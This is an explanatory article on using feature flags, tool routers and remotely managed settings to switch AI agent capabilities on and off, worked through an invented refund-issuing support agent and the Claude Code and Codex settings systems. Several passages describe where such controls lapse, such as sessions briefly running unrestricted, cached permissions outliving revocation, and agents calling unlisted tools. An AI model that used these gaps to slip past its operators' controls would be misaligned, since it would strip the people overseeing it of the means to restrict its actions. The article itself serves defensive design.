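# Feature flags and dynamic configuration as runtime gates on AI agent capabilities

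## What is a feature flag, and what can it switch on in an AI agent?

A feature flag is a named value that a running program looks up to decide which behaviour to use. The value is usually on or off, though it can also be a number or a piece of text, and the people who run the software can change it without installing new code. Companies use flags to try a feature on a few customers before everyone gets it, and to withdraw it quickly if it causes trouble. Flags are one kind of dynamic configuration, which is any setting that engineers can change in running software without a new release.

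Feature flags are older than AI agents. Fowler (2010), in *Feature Flag*, describes a team that ships its product every two weeks but needs three months to build one feature, so it has to ship several times with the feature half finished. Some writers still call flags "toggles". Flags have since multiplied, and Chandratre and Datar (2026), in *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, counted more than 56,000 across 623 code repositories at the delivery company DoorDash. Companies that build AI agents now use flags too, and a flag may switch on an agent's ability to run commands on someone's computer or pay out money.

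### Deploying code and releasing a behaviour

Deploying code means installing it on the machines where it will run, while releasing a behaviour means making it available to users. Without flags, deploying a new version also releases its new behaviour to everyone. With a flag, a company can deploy on Monday and release on Thursday, release only to its own staff, or never release at all.

The fullest account of the practice comes from the software consultant Pete Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*. One of the examples there is an online shop that has built an estimated shipping date, which so far works for only one of its shipping partners. The product manager would rather show customers nothing until it works for all of them. In code, the flag that hides the estimate is a single conditional:

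```
if flag_is_on("shipping-estimate", customer):
    show_order_page_with_estimate(order)
else:
    show_order_page(order)
```

Both branches are already on the shop's servers. `flag_is_on` looks up the flag's current value. It receives both the flag's name and the customer, so it can return different answers for different people. (The next section covers how it picks them.) Hodgson advises programmers to keep the reasons for the answer out of the conditional. The order page only needs to check whether to show an estimate. If the shop later wants to show it to paying members, or to a random tenth of customers, somebody can change the rule in one place without changing the page's code.

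Fowler adds that some teams set flags when they build the program rather than when it runs. A build-time flag has the small advantage of keeping the hidden code out of the finished program. But nobody can change the flag in a copy that is already running, so it can't be used to remove a capability from a running agent.

Fowler regards release flags as the last resort for getting a feature into production. Fowler prefers to ship the feature in small usable pieces or, failing that, to build the whole feature before adding the button that leads to it.

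### Hodgson's four kinds

Flags that look identical in code can serve quite different purposes. Hodgson sorts them into four kinds by how long a flag lasts and how dynamic its value is.

| Kind | Purpose | Lifetime | How the value varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Hide unfinished or unannounced features | A week or two, sometimes longer for a product launch | Hardly at all within one version of the software |
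| Experiment | Compare two versions on different groups of users | Hours to weeks | From user to user, but steady for each user |
| Ops | Let operators turn off or reduce a behaviour when systems are in trouble | Mostly short, though a few stay almost indefinitely | Operators must be able to change it very quickly |
| Permissioning | Give particular users particular features | Often years | From user to user, at every request |

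Long-lived ops flags are kill switches that operators keep ready to turn a behaviour off immediately. Hodgson advised an online retailer that used such switches to turn off many non-critical parts of its purchasing pages just before a product launch expected to bring heavy traffic.

A flag can be "dynamic" in two ways. An operator can change its setting, such as by switching a kill switch from on to off, and that change needs to be delivered quickly. A flag can also return different results for different users, even if nobody edits its rules for years. Permissioning flags work this way, so they need reliable information about who is making each request.

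Hodgson warns against managing all four kinds in the same way, and notes that a flag can move between them. A panel of recommended products might start behind a release flag, go through an experiment, and end up behind an ops flag that can turn it off on busy days. For agents the kinds overlap even more. A flag on a risky tool may hide the tool while engineers finish it and later restrict it to certain customers, and throughout that time an operator may use the same flag to turn the tool off when it goes wrong. Its owners therefore have to manage it as a long-lived flag, even if they first planned to keep it for only two weeks.

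### Agents, tool calls and the tool router

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, a definition Willison (2025) recorded from Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic. A program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the form its inputs must take. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file or issue a refund. Ordinary software carries out the request, because the model "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*), and adds the result to the conversation. The program then sends the updated conversation back to the model, and the process repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit.

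That division of labour makes flags possible for agents, because conventional code always runs between the model's request and the action, and a conditional can go there. This code is the tool router, which can allow, refuse or hold each tool call. *Agentao* (2026) describes a system for running agents in which a function returns "allow", "prompt" or "deny" for every proposed call, where "prompt" means stopping to ask a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses lists of rules to similar effect. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can set it to ask before pushing code to a shared repository and to refuse to fetch web pages.

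The company deploying the agent usually has to supply this gate. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of vendors' documentation, notes that Anthropic does not control access tool by tool at its API, the interface through which other companies' programs reach the model, and leaves the decision to the application. The exceptions are a few tools, such as web search, that Anthropic runs on its own servers. The deploying company's program may never handle the individual search, so its flag has to act earlier, on the list of tools the program sends with each request.

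A flag can therefore remove a tool from the list sent to the model, or leave it there and have the router refuse the call. If the tool is removed, the model has no description of it and little reason to request it. *ToolRegistry* (2025), which describes a library for managing tools, reports that sending only the relevant tools also reduces the amount of text the model has to process. But the list only influences which calls the model attempts, so a tool that can do damage needs the check in the router, which applies regardless of which tools are on the list.

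### What a company can put behind a flag

The simplest case is a per-tool flag, which switches one tool on or off for an agent. In the agent platform Lyzr's *Toggle Tool*, a single request sets a tool's `enabled` value to true or false. *ToolRegistry* also lets programmers tag each tool, for instance as read-only, destructive or network-dependent, and then disable every tool with a given tag in one step.

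A per-permission flag changes how far a tool may go, for example by granting read or write access. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* describes three approval modes for Codex, the company's coding agent. In Read-only, Codex can browse files but makes no changes until the user approves a plan. In Auto, the default, it edits files and runs commands inside the working directory, and asks before it goes outside that directory or uses the network. Full Access lets it work across the whole machine without asking. Each mode sets both the agent's reach and the need for human approval, though a company could control these with separate flags. The user picks the mode on their own computer, so this example shows what software can switch, but doesn't settle whether the user, the user's employer or the vendor controls the switch.

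Employers control some of these switches. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which it asks the user's permission less often, and an organisation can disable that mode for its staff through a centrally managed setting. Anthropic's *Changelog* describes a bug in which a session already in auto mode stayed there when the setting arrived mid-session. Anthropic fixed it so that the running session drops back to the default mode.

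One kind of spending limit caps what the agent costs to run. Google suggests that developers using Firebase, its app development platform, remotely adjust which models an app calls, how often it calls them, and how long their answers may be. The other kind caps what the agent may spend or give away, for example by setting the largest refund it can issue without a person's approval.

The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user input) and the model's name are both text, so they can be configuration values too. Firebase's guide shows how to store both as remote parameters, so that a developer can rewrite the instructions or move every user to a newer model without releasing a new version of the app. A post from Firebase (2026) also describes keeping the tool descriptions on the server with the prompt. Switching off a refund tool has one predictable effect, while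 a new model or a reworded prompt may alter how the agent uses all of its tools.

Flags can also control an agent's safeguards. Firebase recommends keeping a model's safety settings in remote parameters, so that developers can change them if they discover a problem after launch. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes a Python version of Codex with 30 flagged extensions, one of which, `GUARDIAN`, controls a check in which a language model assesses the risk of a tool call before it runs. Off is the cautious setting for nearly all the other flags in this section, so an operator in a hurry will choose it, but turning off a safeguard gives the agent more freedom.

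### Flags in Claude Code

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, which it attributed to human error in packaging. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reported, citing an Anthropic spokesperson, that the code contained dozens of feature flags for capabilities that appeared fully built but had not shipped. One was an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is idle. Another would let Claude review its latest session and apply lessons from it to later conversations. Axios' third example, controlling Claude from a phone or another browser, had already reached Claude Code users, so a flag does not prove that a feature is unreleased.

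The leak also doesn't prove that Anthropic could have turned the feature on remotely. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that several of the undisclosed features sat behind flags that compile to "false" in the published version. Those are build-time flags, so switching them on would take a new version of the program. The leak is good evidence that Anthropic finishes capabilities well before it releases them, but weaker evidence that it can control them at run time.

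Anthropic's *Environment variables* explains that Claude Code turns some features on through flags that it fetches from Anthropic. Users who block the fetching lose Remote Control, the phone-and-browser feature from the Axios report, and cannot message sessions on other machines. On certain Windows computers, they no longer get a tool that runs PowerShell commands by default, and subscribers to several plans can no longer have sessions start in auto mode by default. Anthropic's remote flags therefore affect which tools the agent has, whether it can reach beyond one machine, and how often it asks for permission.

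### A support agent that issues refunds

Real deployments rarely come with public figures, so an invented one will serve for working out speeds, costs and failures. An online shop runs a customer-support agent with 12 tools. Most of them do harmless things like looking up an order or tracking a parcel. One of them, `issue_refund`, sends money back to a customer. At any time the agent has 200 sessions open, each making 6 tool calls a minute, and one call in every 100 is a refund:

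- 200 sessions × 6 calls = 1,200 tool calls a minute
- 1,200 ÷ 100 = 12 refunds a minute
- 12 × 60 × 24 = 17,280 refunds a day

That is a refund every five seconds across the shop, but only about one every 17 minutes in any single session. An employee watching one conversation could easily miss a fault that was costing the shop money.

The shop's tool router, with one per-tool flag for each tool and a per-permission flag for the size of refunds, might look like this:

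```
function route(call, session):
    if not flag("tool." + call.name, session):
        return refuse(call)
    if call.name == "issue_refund":
        if call.amount > flag("refund.limit", session):
            return hold_for_human(call)
    return run(call)
```

Turning `tool.issue_refund` off makes the router refuse 12 calls a minute and leaves the other 1,188 alone, so customers can still ask where their parcels are. Setting `refund.limit` to 50 lets small refunds through and holds the rest for a member of staff. Setting it to zero holds every refund, so the same number controls both spending and human approval, and staff then have 12 held refunds a minute to handle. The payment system separately checks whether the agent is authorized to issue refunds, and neither setting changes that check.

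## How does a flag platform decide which agents get a capability?

When the shop's tool router runs `flag("tool.issue_refund", session)`, the answer comes from rules that somebody has set on a flag platform. Many programs ask for it through OpenFeature, an open standard for reading flags. OpenFeature's *Flag evaluation* separates the interface that a program calls from the provider, the component that connects it to a particular platform, so the shop could change platforms without rewriting its router. In OpenFeature's form, the lookup is:

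```
client.getBooleanValue("tool.issue_refund", false, context)
```

The `context` describes who is asking. The `false` is the coded default, which the program uses if the lookup fails.

### One lookup from start to finish

The program usually downloads the rules before it needs them. *Flags v. gates*, an engineer's account of one such system, describes server processes that loaded every flag at startup and refreshed them periodically from a database. Checking a flag was very fast, but the system couldn't cope with flags that listed tens of thousands of users, because every process held the whole list in memory. Alternatively, the program can send the context to a remote service that works out the value, and OpenFeature has a standard protocol for this. The shop would then need at least 1,200 network requests a minute, one for each tool call. (The next section covers changes that arrive late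 or not at all.)

The program then supplies the context. OpenFeature's *Evaluation Context* provides for a targeting key, which identifies the subject of the lookup, and for any other fields the program wants to add. For one of the shop's customers it might be:

```
targetingKey: "customer-48213"
country:      "IE"
staff:        false
fraud_review: false
agent:        "support"
session:      "s-90177"
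```

The router may be in a different part of the program from the code that identifies the customer. OpenFeature therefore lets a programmer set the context once, when a request arrives, and every flag lookup in the chain of calls that follows uses it. Work that the agent starts outside that chain, such as an overnight job, needs its own context.

Next come the targeting rules. The flag service from Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, tries them in order of priority and stops at the first match. The refund flag might have three rules and a default:

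1. If the customer's account is under fraud review, return false.
2. If the customer is a member of staff, return true.
3. If the customer is in Ireland, return true for 5% of customers.
4. Otherwise, return false.

Swapping the first two rules would give automatic refunds to staff who are under fraud review. Customer 48213 matches neither rule, so the platform moves on to the third and calculates whether this customer is in the 5%.

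Platforms differ in how they treat the other 95% of Irish customers. On Datadog's platform, these customers pass to the next rule, according to Datadog's *Traffic splitting*, so a broader rule further down could still give them the tool. On LaunchDarkly, another flag platform, percentage rules assign a value to everyone who matches, so no later rule is checked. Copying rules from one platform to the other may therefore change which customers get the tool.

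The "otherwise" line is the platform's default, which staff can edit there, whereas the coded default is part of the program. Cloudflare also serves the platform's default when someone disables the flag. If that default is "on", disabling the flag gives the tool to everyone, including the accounts under fraud review. For a tool like refunds, both defaults should be off.

Finally, the program logs the decision. *Semantic conventions for feature flags in events*, from the open monitoring-data standard OpenTelemetry, lists the fields to record, including the flag's name, the value returned, the identifier from the context and the type of any error, such as a missing targeting key. If the shop also logs the session's identifier, it can later find out why the agent had the refund tool in a particular conversation.

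### Gatekeeper at Facebook

By 2014, Facebook was already using a tool called Gatekeeper to control which users got a feature, on a huge scale. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes how Gatekeeper first checks a set of conditions, called restraints, which might concern the user's country, device or number of friends, or whether the user works for Facebook. It then admits a set share, such as 1% or 10%, of the users who meet them all. Programmers wrote hundreds of restraints in ordinary code, and engineers combined them through configuration into tens of thousands of gates.

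A typical launch began with the engineers who had built the feature. It then went to 1%, 10% and 100% of employees, to 5% of users in one region, and to 1%, 10% and 100% of users worldwide. A shop could follow the same path with its refund tool, though its employees are unlikely to try to cheat the agent, so the employee stage would be a poor test for fraud.

Facebook's servers made billions of these checks a second, which took up a significant share of the processing power of its front-end servers. Tang and colleagues considered this worthwhile. An agent needs far fewer checks, and checking a flag at every tool call takes almost no compute compared with running the model. A 2023 article from the engineering conference series @Scale still named Gatekeeper as the feature-flag tool at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

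### How a percentage picks customers

A platform could pick 5% of customers by drawing a random number at each lookup, but then the same customer would keep gaining and losing the tool. Platforms instead calculate a fixed number for each customer:

```
bucket = hash(flag name, salt, customer key) modulo 100,000
on if bucket < threshold
```

A hash function turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The salt is an extra piece of text stored with the flag, and changing it reshuffles everybody. "Modulo 100,000" means the remainder after dividing by 100,000, which is simply the last five digits, so every customer lands in a bucket from 0 to 99,999. For a 5% rollout the threshold is 5,000, and for 20% it is 20,000. With some invented hashes:

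| Customer | Hash | Bucket | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48213 | 7,730,203,417 | 3,417 | On | On |
| 48214 | 1,904,412,346 | 12,346 | Off | On |
| 48215 | 5,550,071,902 | 71,902 | Off | Off |

Raising the percentage raises the threshold but doesn't change any customer's bucket. Any bucket below 5,000 is also below 20,000, so the first 5% of customers keep the tool and another 15% get it. If the shop picked a new random 20% instead, about four in five of the original group would lose the tool.

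LaunchDarkly's *Percentage rollouts* describes nearly the same method, except that it numbers buckets from 1 and also hashes the kind of context, such as user or device. Each bucket is 0.001% of the total, and a rollout percentage can be set to three decimal places.

Including the flag's name in the hash keeps the same customers from going first in every rollout. It also means that two flags set to 5% apply to mostly different customers. Suppose the shop puts the refund tool behind one flag and new instructions for handling refunds behind another, both at 5%. Only about 0.25% of customers (5% of 5%) would get both, while about 4.75% would get the tool without the instructions. LaunchDarkly's solution is to define a segment, a named group of customers, and have both flags target it.

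### Which key to use

The formula works with any identifier, and the choice determines who shares a bucket. If the shop uses a new identifier for every request, an agent can have a tool at one step of a task and lose it at the next. It might look up an order, tell the customer a refund is due, and then be unable to issue it. Cloudflare's *Percentage rollouts* recommends per-request identifiers only where the same user can safely get different results, such as turning on extra logging for 1% of requests.

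If the context accidentally omits the targeting key and any other identifier, Cloudflare assigns the bucket at random on every evaluation, so an agent that fails can try again. With a 5% chance each time, an agent that attempts a refund ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Using the session as the key keeps the tool either on or off for a whole conversation. But a customer who doesn't get an automatic refund can start a new conversation for another chance at one. Using the customer as the key prevents that, as long as the customer can't easily open a new account.

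A vendor that supplies the agent to many shops might assign the capability by organisation instead. Every user in an organisation then receives the same value, according to LaunchDarkly's *Experiment traffic assignment*. This makes the agent easier to support, but a fault affects the whole organisation at once. There are also far fewer organisations than users, so the actual share can be well off the target. With 40 client shops, a 5% rollout would include two on average, but there is a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) that it would include none.

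A rollout to exactly 5% of users or organisations may not cover 5% of tool calls. Say the vendor has 100 client shops. Ninety-nine make 1,200 tool calls a minute each and one very large shop makes 60,000, for a total of 178,800. If the rollout picks five ordinary shops, they make 6,000 calls a minute, or 3.4% of the total. If it picks the large shop and four others, they make 64,800, or 36%. The share would average 5% over many draws, but the vendor draws only once. It should count calls and refunds as well as organisations, and probably give its largest client a separate rule.

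Some agents have no user. If a LaunchDarkly percentage rollout applies to users and a context of another kind reaches the rule, the platform serves the first value in the rollout's list that has a share above zero. In the company's example, a flag meant to enable a feature for 50% of users also enables it for every device that reaches the rule. LaunchDarkly calls this rare for most rules, but the shop's overnight agent, which works without a customer, could get the refund tool this way while the rollout is set to 5%. To prevent this, the shop can add a rule above the rollout to return false for agents without a customer.

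### Hiding the tool or refusing the call

The router has to check the flag even if the program leaves a switched-off tool out of the model's list, because models sometimes call tools that aren't on their list (Czapla, 2026, *The unauthorized tool call problem*). Hiding the tool is still useful, because a model without a refund tool is less likely to promise a refund. The simplest arrangement is to set the list when a session starts and have the router check the flag on every call.

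Controlling a capability is harder when its flag changes in the middle of a session. AI companies keep a prompt cache, which stores the work their model has already done on the start of a request so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again at every step. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* explains that the tool definitions come first, then the system prompt, then the messages. A change at one level invalidates that level and everything after it, so a flag that changes the tool definitions invalidates the entire cache.

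A single change costs little. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list cached input for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $0.10 per million tokens (the pieces of words that models process), a twentieth of the usual $2. If each of the shop's 200 sessions contains 50,000 tokens, the next round of requests costs $1 with the cache and $20 without it, plus any charge for rebuilding the cache. The replies will also be slower. A flag that keeps changing the list could cause the extra cost and delay repeatedly.

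On the newest Claude models, editing the tool list can also make requests fail. The API checks whether anything before the model's earlier reasoning, including the tools, has changed. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company introduced this check to make it harder for others to train models on Claude's reasoning. The check applies to every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 and, on several other models, to accounts created since August 31, 2026. If a program edits the list mid-conversation, the API returns an error unless the developer has chosen to drop the affected reasoning, in which case the model continues without it. A shop that turned off refunds by editing the list could therefore break all 200 conversations, including those that had nothing to do with refunds.

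Developers can avoid this by adding to the conversation instead of editing it. Since July 2026, Anthropic has offered a beta feature for adding and removing tools between turns while keeping the cache. On Amazon's cloud service, the program appends a message announcing the addition or removal and leaves everything before it unchanged, according to AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*.

They can also leave the list unchanged and rely on the check at call time. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes both approaches in Claude Code. If a user bans an entire tool, Claude can't call it from the next request onwards, and on most models the tool definitions don't change. If the user bans only some uses of a tool, such as deleting files from the command line, Claude Code checks the rule when Claude attempts a call. Per-permission flags suit the second approach because the tool remains available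 for other uses.

How the program refuses a disabled capability also matters, because it affects whether the agent can continue. In October 2026 Anthropic gave organisations a switch for web fetch, the tool that reads web pages. With the switch off, an ordinary API request that lists the tool fails entirely. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, only the web fetch call fails, and the agent receives an error result that it can work around.

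Withdrawing a tool can also disrupt a plan already under way. *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, by Manus, the company behind a general-purpose agent, advises against adding or removing tools mid-task unless absolutely necessary. One reason is the cache, and ZenML's *Context Engineering Strategies for Production AI Agents* adds that the change may confuse the model. Manus leaves the definitions in place and masks the tools it wants to withhold, so the model can't select them.

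In the shop, an agent might have cancelled an order and promised the money back just before someone turns off refunds. A bare error may lead it to try again, whereas a refusal that explains the situation lets it hand the customer over to staff. The shop can also keep ordinary rollout changes out of running conversations by using two flags:

```
at the start of a session:
    session.has_refunds = flag("rollout.issue_refund", session)

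at each refund call:
    if not session.has_refunds or not flag("tool.issue_refund", session):
        return refuse(call, "Refunds are off. Hand over to staff.")
```

A change to the percentage then waits for the next conversation, while the kill switch, `tool.issue_refund`, still applies to the next refund.

### Rollouts that advance and reverse automatically

Cloudflare suggests raising a rollout by hand from 5% to 25%, 50% and 100% while watching errors, speed, product metrics and user feedback. LaunchDarkly's *Progressive rollouts* can raise the share automatically on a schedule. A schedule alone will keep expanding access to the tool even if the agent is making serious mistakes, so a safe automatic rollout also needs a test at each step.

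Facebook used tests of this sort when it tried configuration changes on a few servers first. Engineers specified the metrics to watch and a rule for passing. For instance, users' click-through rate on the servers with the change could not be more than a set percentage below the rate on the others. For the refund tool, a similar procedure might be:

```
for share in 5%, 25%, 50%:
    set the rollout to share
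    wait
    if mistake_rate(with tool) > mistake_rate(without tool) + margin:
        set the rollout to 0%
        alert staff and stop
set the rollout to 100%
```

The comparison has to happen before the last step, because at 100% there is no group without the tool.

The wait before each increase has to be long enough for the metric to reveal a problem. If the first 5% of customers ask for refunds as often as everyone else, they account for 864 of the 17,280 refunds a day, or 36 an hour. If staff get 1% of refunds wrong and the agent gets 2% wrong, the shop would expect 0.7 mistakes instead of 0.4 after an hour, a difference too small to detect. After a day it would expect about 17 instead of 9, and when 9 are expected, chance alone would seldom produce more than 14. A rollout that advanced every hour would reach all customers in three hours, long before the first group could have revealed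 the problem.

A restarted rollout may not begin with the same customers. LaunchDarkly's manual percentage rollouts keep the same group when someone stops and restarts them, but the company says its progressive rollouts behave differently.

The test also depends on the shop finding the mistakes. A customer who receives too much money has little reason to complain, so the shop would need to audit a sample of refunds at each step. Otherwise the mistake rate could look fine all the way to a 100% rollout.

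## How soon does a flag change reach a running agent, and what if it cannot be delivered?

When somebody turns off `tool.issue_refund`, the platform saves the change immediately, but the shop's router keeps issuing refunds until its own copy of the flag changes. This propagation delay normally lasts between a second and an hour, depending on how the program gets its flags, though one outage could have stretched it to about 12 hours.

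### Streaming, polling and caching

With streaming, a program keeps a connection to the flag platform open, and the platform sends each change over that connection as soon as someone saves it. The change usually arrives within about a second. With polling, the program requests the latest values at regular intervals, so a change arrives only with the next request. Either way, the program caches the values, and a cache on disk survives a restart.

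Suppose each of the shop's 200 sessions runs as a separate program, and the programs poll at evenly spread times. After the change, the number of programs that still allow refunds falls steadily from 200 to 0 over one polling interval. Together they make half the calls that they would make in a full interval:

```
calls on the old setting = calls a minute × interval in minutes ÷ 2
```

| How the change arrives | Average delay | Tool calls on the old setting | Refunds among them |
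|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming | 1 second | 20 | About 0 |
| Polling every minute | 30 seconds | 600 | 6 |
| Polling every hour | 30 minutes | 36,000 | 360 |

Only the last column matters for the refund switch. The number of tool calls would matter if the shop were trying to stop the whole agent.

If one server program ran all 200 sessions, the averages would be the same but the results would vary more. With hourly polling, the shop might issue no further refunds or as many as 720.

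Caches between the platform and the program add further delay. Many platforms send flags through a content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers that keep copies of data close to its users. If the CDN keeps each copy for five minutes and the program polls every minute, a change can take six minutes to arrive.

Staff also need time to notice the problem. If that takes ten minutes, the agent pays out 120 refunds before anyone changes the flag. Replacing hourly polling with one-minute polling prevents about 354 refunds on average, while switching from that to streaming prevents only another six. This shop would do better to poll every minute and work on noticing faults sooner.

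### When the flag platform itself fails

A kill switch works only if staff can sign in to the platform and save the change, and the platform then delivers it. Either step can fail on its own. LaunchDarkly (2026) reported on February 26 that some customers were having trouble signing in and using its web app, although flag delivery was mostly working. Agents would have kept running as usual, but staff might have been unable to turn off a tool.

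Delivery can also fail for only some programs. LaunchDarkly's *Flag delivery errors in Streaming API* (2026) reports that for 12 minutes on August 26, server programs ran into errors when opening new streaming connections, while existing connections kept working. A change to LaunchDarkly's internal configuration caused the errors. LaunchDarkly's *Elevated Streaming Errors in Europe* (2026) describes an earlier fault, on May 4, that made some programs in Europe slow to start or time out while connecting. The company took more than five hours to fix it. Faults like these mostly affect programs that are just starting, such as an overnight agent or the extra servers a shop adds on a busy day.

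Polling has had long delays too. On August 17, a fault at LaunchDarkly's CDN provider delayed polled flag updates. Pulsetic's *Flag Updates via Polling API delayed* (2026), a page on an outage-tracking site, lists the incident as lasting 5 hours and 26 minutes. In the worst case, a shop that turned off refunds at the start would have issued another 3,912, even if its programs polled every minute.

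The 12-hour failure was on October 20, 2025, when Amazon's cloud was also having problems. According to LaunchDarkly, its engineers made a change at 11:48 a.m. to reduce load on its web app, but the change sent flag traffic along an older route whose caches were empty. Customers' programs retried so often that they overwhelmed the streaming service, and LaunchDarkly couldn't add servers because Amazon's cloud was struggling to supply them. At the peak, about 99% of connections from server programs failed worldwide. Europe recovered quickly, but streaming in the United States was down until late that night, and the last services recovered at 12:05 a.m. A shop that had no other way to turn off refunds could have issued about 8,800 in that time.

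Programs can avoid adding to such an overload by waiting longer after each failed attempt. Unity, a game-software company, gave customers this advice in January when its configuration service was slow, and told them to use cached or local values in the meantime (*Remote Config incident*, 2026).

Two failures in autumn 2026 were shorter or milder. ConfigCat, another flag platform, had a major outage lasting nine minutes on September 20, according to *September 2026* (2026) from the outage tracker Pingoru. ConfigCat posted no explanation. From the afternoon of October 2, LaunchDarkly applied automatic rollout changes late. Pingoru's *Delays in Guarded Rollouts, Progressive Rollouts, Release Pipelines, and Experimentation* (2026) shows the incident still open more than eight hours later. LaunchDarkly said that rollouts stayed at their current stage and that none had advanced or stopped incorrectly.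 A late increase from 5% to 25% does not harm the refund shop, but a late reversal would leave the first customers with a faulty tool. It is unclear from the notice whether reversals were also late.

In November, LaunchDarkly fixed a fault that had prevented some of its email notifications from arriving (LaunchDarkly, 2026). Staff who rely on those emails might not have known they needed to act.

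The shop therefore needs a second way to stop refunds that doesn't depend on the flag platform. It could keep an off switch on its own servers, or have the payments team withdraw the agent's credentials. Staff should practise using this backup, including when they can't sign in to the platform.

### Fail open, fail closed or fail stale

A program that can't obtain a flag's value can fail open, which means allowing the behaviour the flag controls, or fail closed, which means refusing it. If it has a last known good value, it can also fail stale, which means continuing to use that value.

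One outage can produce several of these results at once. On July 10, 2026, LaunchDarkly's web app and flag delivery both failed. LaunchDarkly's *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate* (2026) told customers that programs with a cache should keep the last known values, and that others would fall back to the defaults in their code. If the shop's refund flag had been on and it had started new servers that morning, the old servers would have kept issuing refunds while the new ones refused them.

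A coded default of `false` is safe for a flag that grants a tool, but wrong for one that runs a fraud check:

```
flag("tool.issue_refund",  default = false)   # grants a tool
flag("refund.limit",       default = 0)       # restricts it
flag("check.refund_fraud", default = true)    # runs a safeguard
```

The best choice also depends on whether the program has ever received a value. For the shop, reasonable settings would be:

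| What the flag does | No value has ever arrived | The platform stops responding later |
|---|---|---|
| Grants the refund tool | Off | Keep the last value for 15 minutes, then off |
| Bans refunds to new accounts | Ban | Keep the last value for 15 minutes, then ban |
| Runs the fraud check | Run it | Keep the last value for 15 minutes, then run it |

The argument for failing stale with the refund tool is that most platform outages don't happen during an emergency. Refusing refunds as soon as the agent loses contact with the flag platform would needlessly send staff 12 customers a minute. But an outage and an emergency can coincide, because a cloud failure may break both the shop's order records and its flag platform. A 15-minute limit on using the stale flag value means the agent can issue at most 180 refunds after losing contact. For a tool that can delete customer records, the limit should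 be close to zero.

A ban in force when an outage begins should stay in force until the outage ends. If the shop has since lifted it, some customers will wait longer for their money, but that is usually better than letting a ban lapse because of a network fault. A restriction that was off or loose should stay that way only for a limited time, because staff may have tightened it without the change reaching the router. If they lowered the refund limit from 50 to 10 just as the platform failed, the router would still be using 50. After 15 minutes, the refund limit should drop to zero so that a person reviews every refund.

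An outage should never turn a safeguard off. If staff had already turned the fraud check off, perhaps because it was rejecting everyone, the router can leave it off for a few minutes before running it again. If the check fails, which is more likely when it uses a model, the router should hold the refund for staff because the check hasn't approved it.

The serious drawback of failing closed is that an outage of the flag platform can become an outage of the agent. If the router refused every call whenever it couldn't reach the platform, a nine-minute outage like ConfigCat's would stop 10,800 tool calls. If only refunds failed closed, the router would refuse 108 calls and let the rest through. A shop that has suffered one complete stoppage may also be tempted to remove the check. After such stoppages, Cloudflare has come to favour failing stale for its own configuration.

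An agent that can't receive a flag change can keep running with restrictions instead of carrying on unchanged or stopping. *Managed settings*, from the data company Snowflake, says that the company's CoCo Desktop app stays open, shows a banner, and denies actions by default when it can't read the administrator's settings file. An agent restricted in this way could still look up orders if its designers had marked that as safe.

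### Claude Code's server-managed settings

A company's administrators can set rules for Claude Code by installing a settings file on each device or by entering settings in an online console for Claude Code to fetch from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code fetches these server-managed settings when it starts and then once an hour during a session. A new ban on a tool can therefore take up to an hour to reach an open session, or half an hour on average. Most changes apply without a restart, but a few, such as a change to the default model, take effect only at the next launch.

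The riskiest moment is the first launch on a machine, when there is no cached copy of the settings. If the developer signs in as Claude Code starts, the program waits up to five seconds for the settings before it opens the session. If the settings take longer, or the developer was already signed in, the session opens while the fetch continues and runs briefly without the restrictions. If the fetch fails, Claude Code continues without the server-managed settings and warns the developer in interactive sessions. Any rules installed on the device still apply.

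On later launches, Claude Code applies most cached settings immediately and fetches new ones in the background. If the fetch fails, it keeps the cached copy. Administrators who want stricter behaviour can set `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`:

| At startup | Fetch succeeds | Fetch fails, cached copy exists | Fetch fails, no cached copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour | New settings | Cached settings | No server-managed settings |
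| With `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` | New settings | Program exits | Program exits |

Claude Code caches this option too, so it also protects later launches. The server can't deliver it before the first fetch, so a company that wants to cover first launches has to install it on the device. For some business customers, Anthropic can also require Claude Code to have their settings before it starts a session, though it will then accept a recent cached copy.

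Anthropic warns that under the strict option, developers can't start Claude Code if their network blocks the settings server. Claude Code normally reaches the model at the same address, so a machine that can't connect to it couldn't do much work anyway. The option makes more difference when only the settings fetch fails, because it then stops developers who could otherwise work. Commands for signing in still work, so a developer whose login has expired can fix the problem.

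The option doesn't cover the hourly fetches. If one fails, the session continues, so a long-running session could keep an old permission for as long as the fault lasts, even at a company that chose the strict setting.

Anthropic's Claude Code applies cached restrictions right away, but not some cached grants. For example, an organisation can supply servers that give Claude extra tools, but Claude Code won't connect to these tool servers from a cached list alone. It waits up to 30 seconds for a successful fetch, and otherwise starts the session without them. It also withholds cached network addresses and credentials until the server confirms them, because a bad address could redirect the request meant to replace it.

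An invalid setting can fail to take effect even when the fetch works. Claude Code applies the valid entries and drops the invalid ones, except for some that fall back to a stricter value. If every entry is invalid and none has a stricter fallback, it keeps the cached settings. An administrator who mistypes a ban on a tool might see it saved in the console while developers can still use the tool. The command `claude doctor` reports whether the settings reached a machine, so it's worth running after any important change.

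### OpenAI's Codex

Codex has a similar feature, called cloud-managed requirements, that lets administrators limit its approval modes, file access and tools. OpenAI's official documentation and Codex's source code differ on what happens when Codex can't fetch these requirements. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* page, as it stood in June 2026, describes a "best-effort" system in which Codex looks for a valid cached copy, then tries to fetch a new one, and fails open (continues without the requirements) if neither works.

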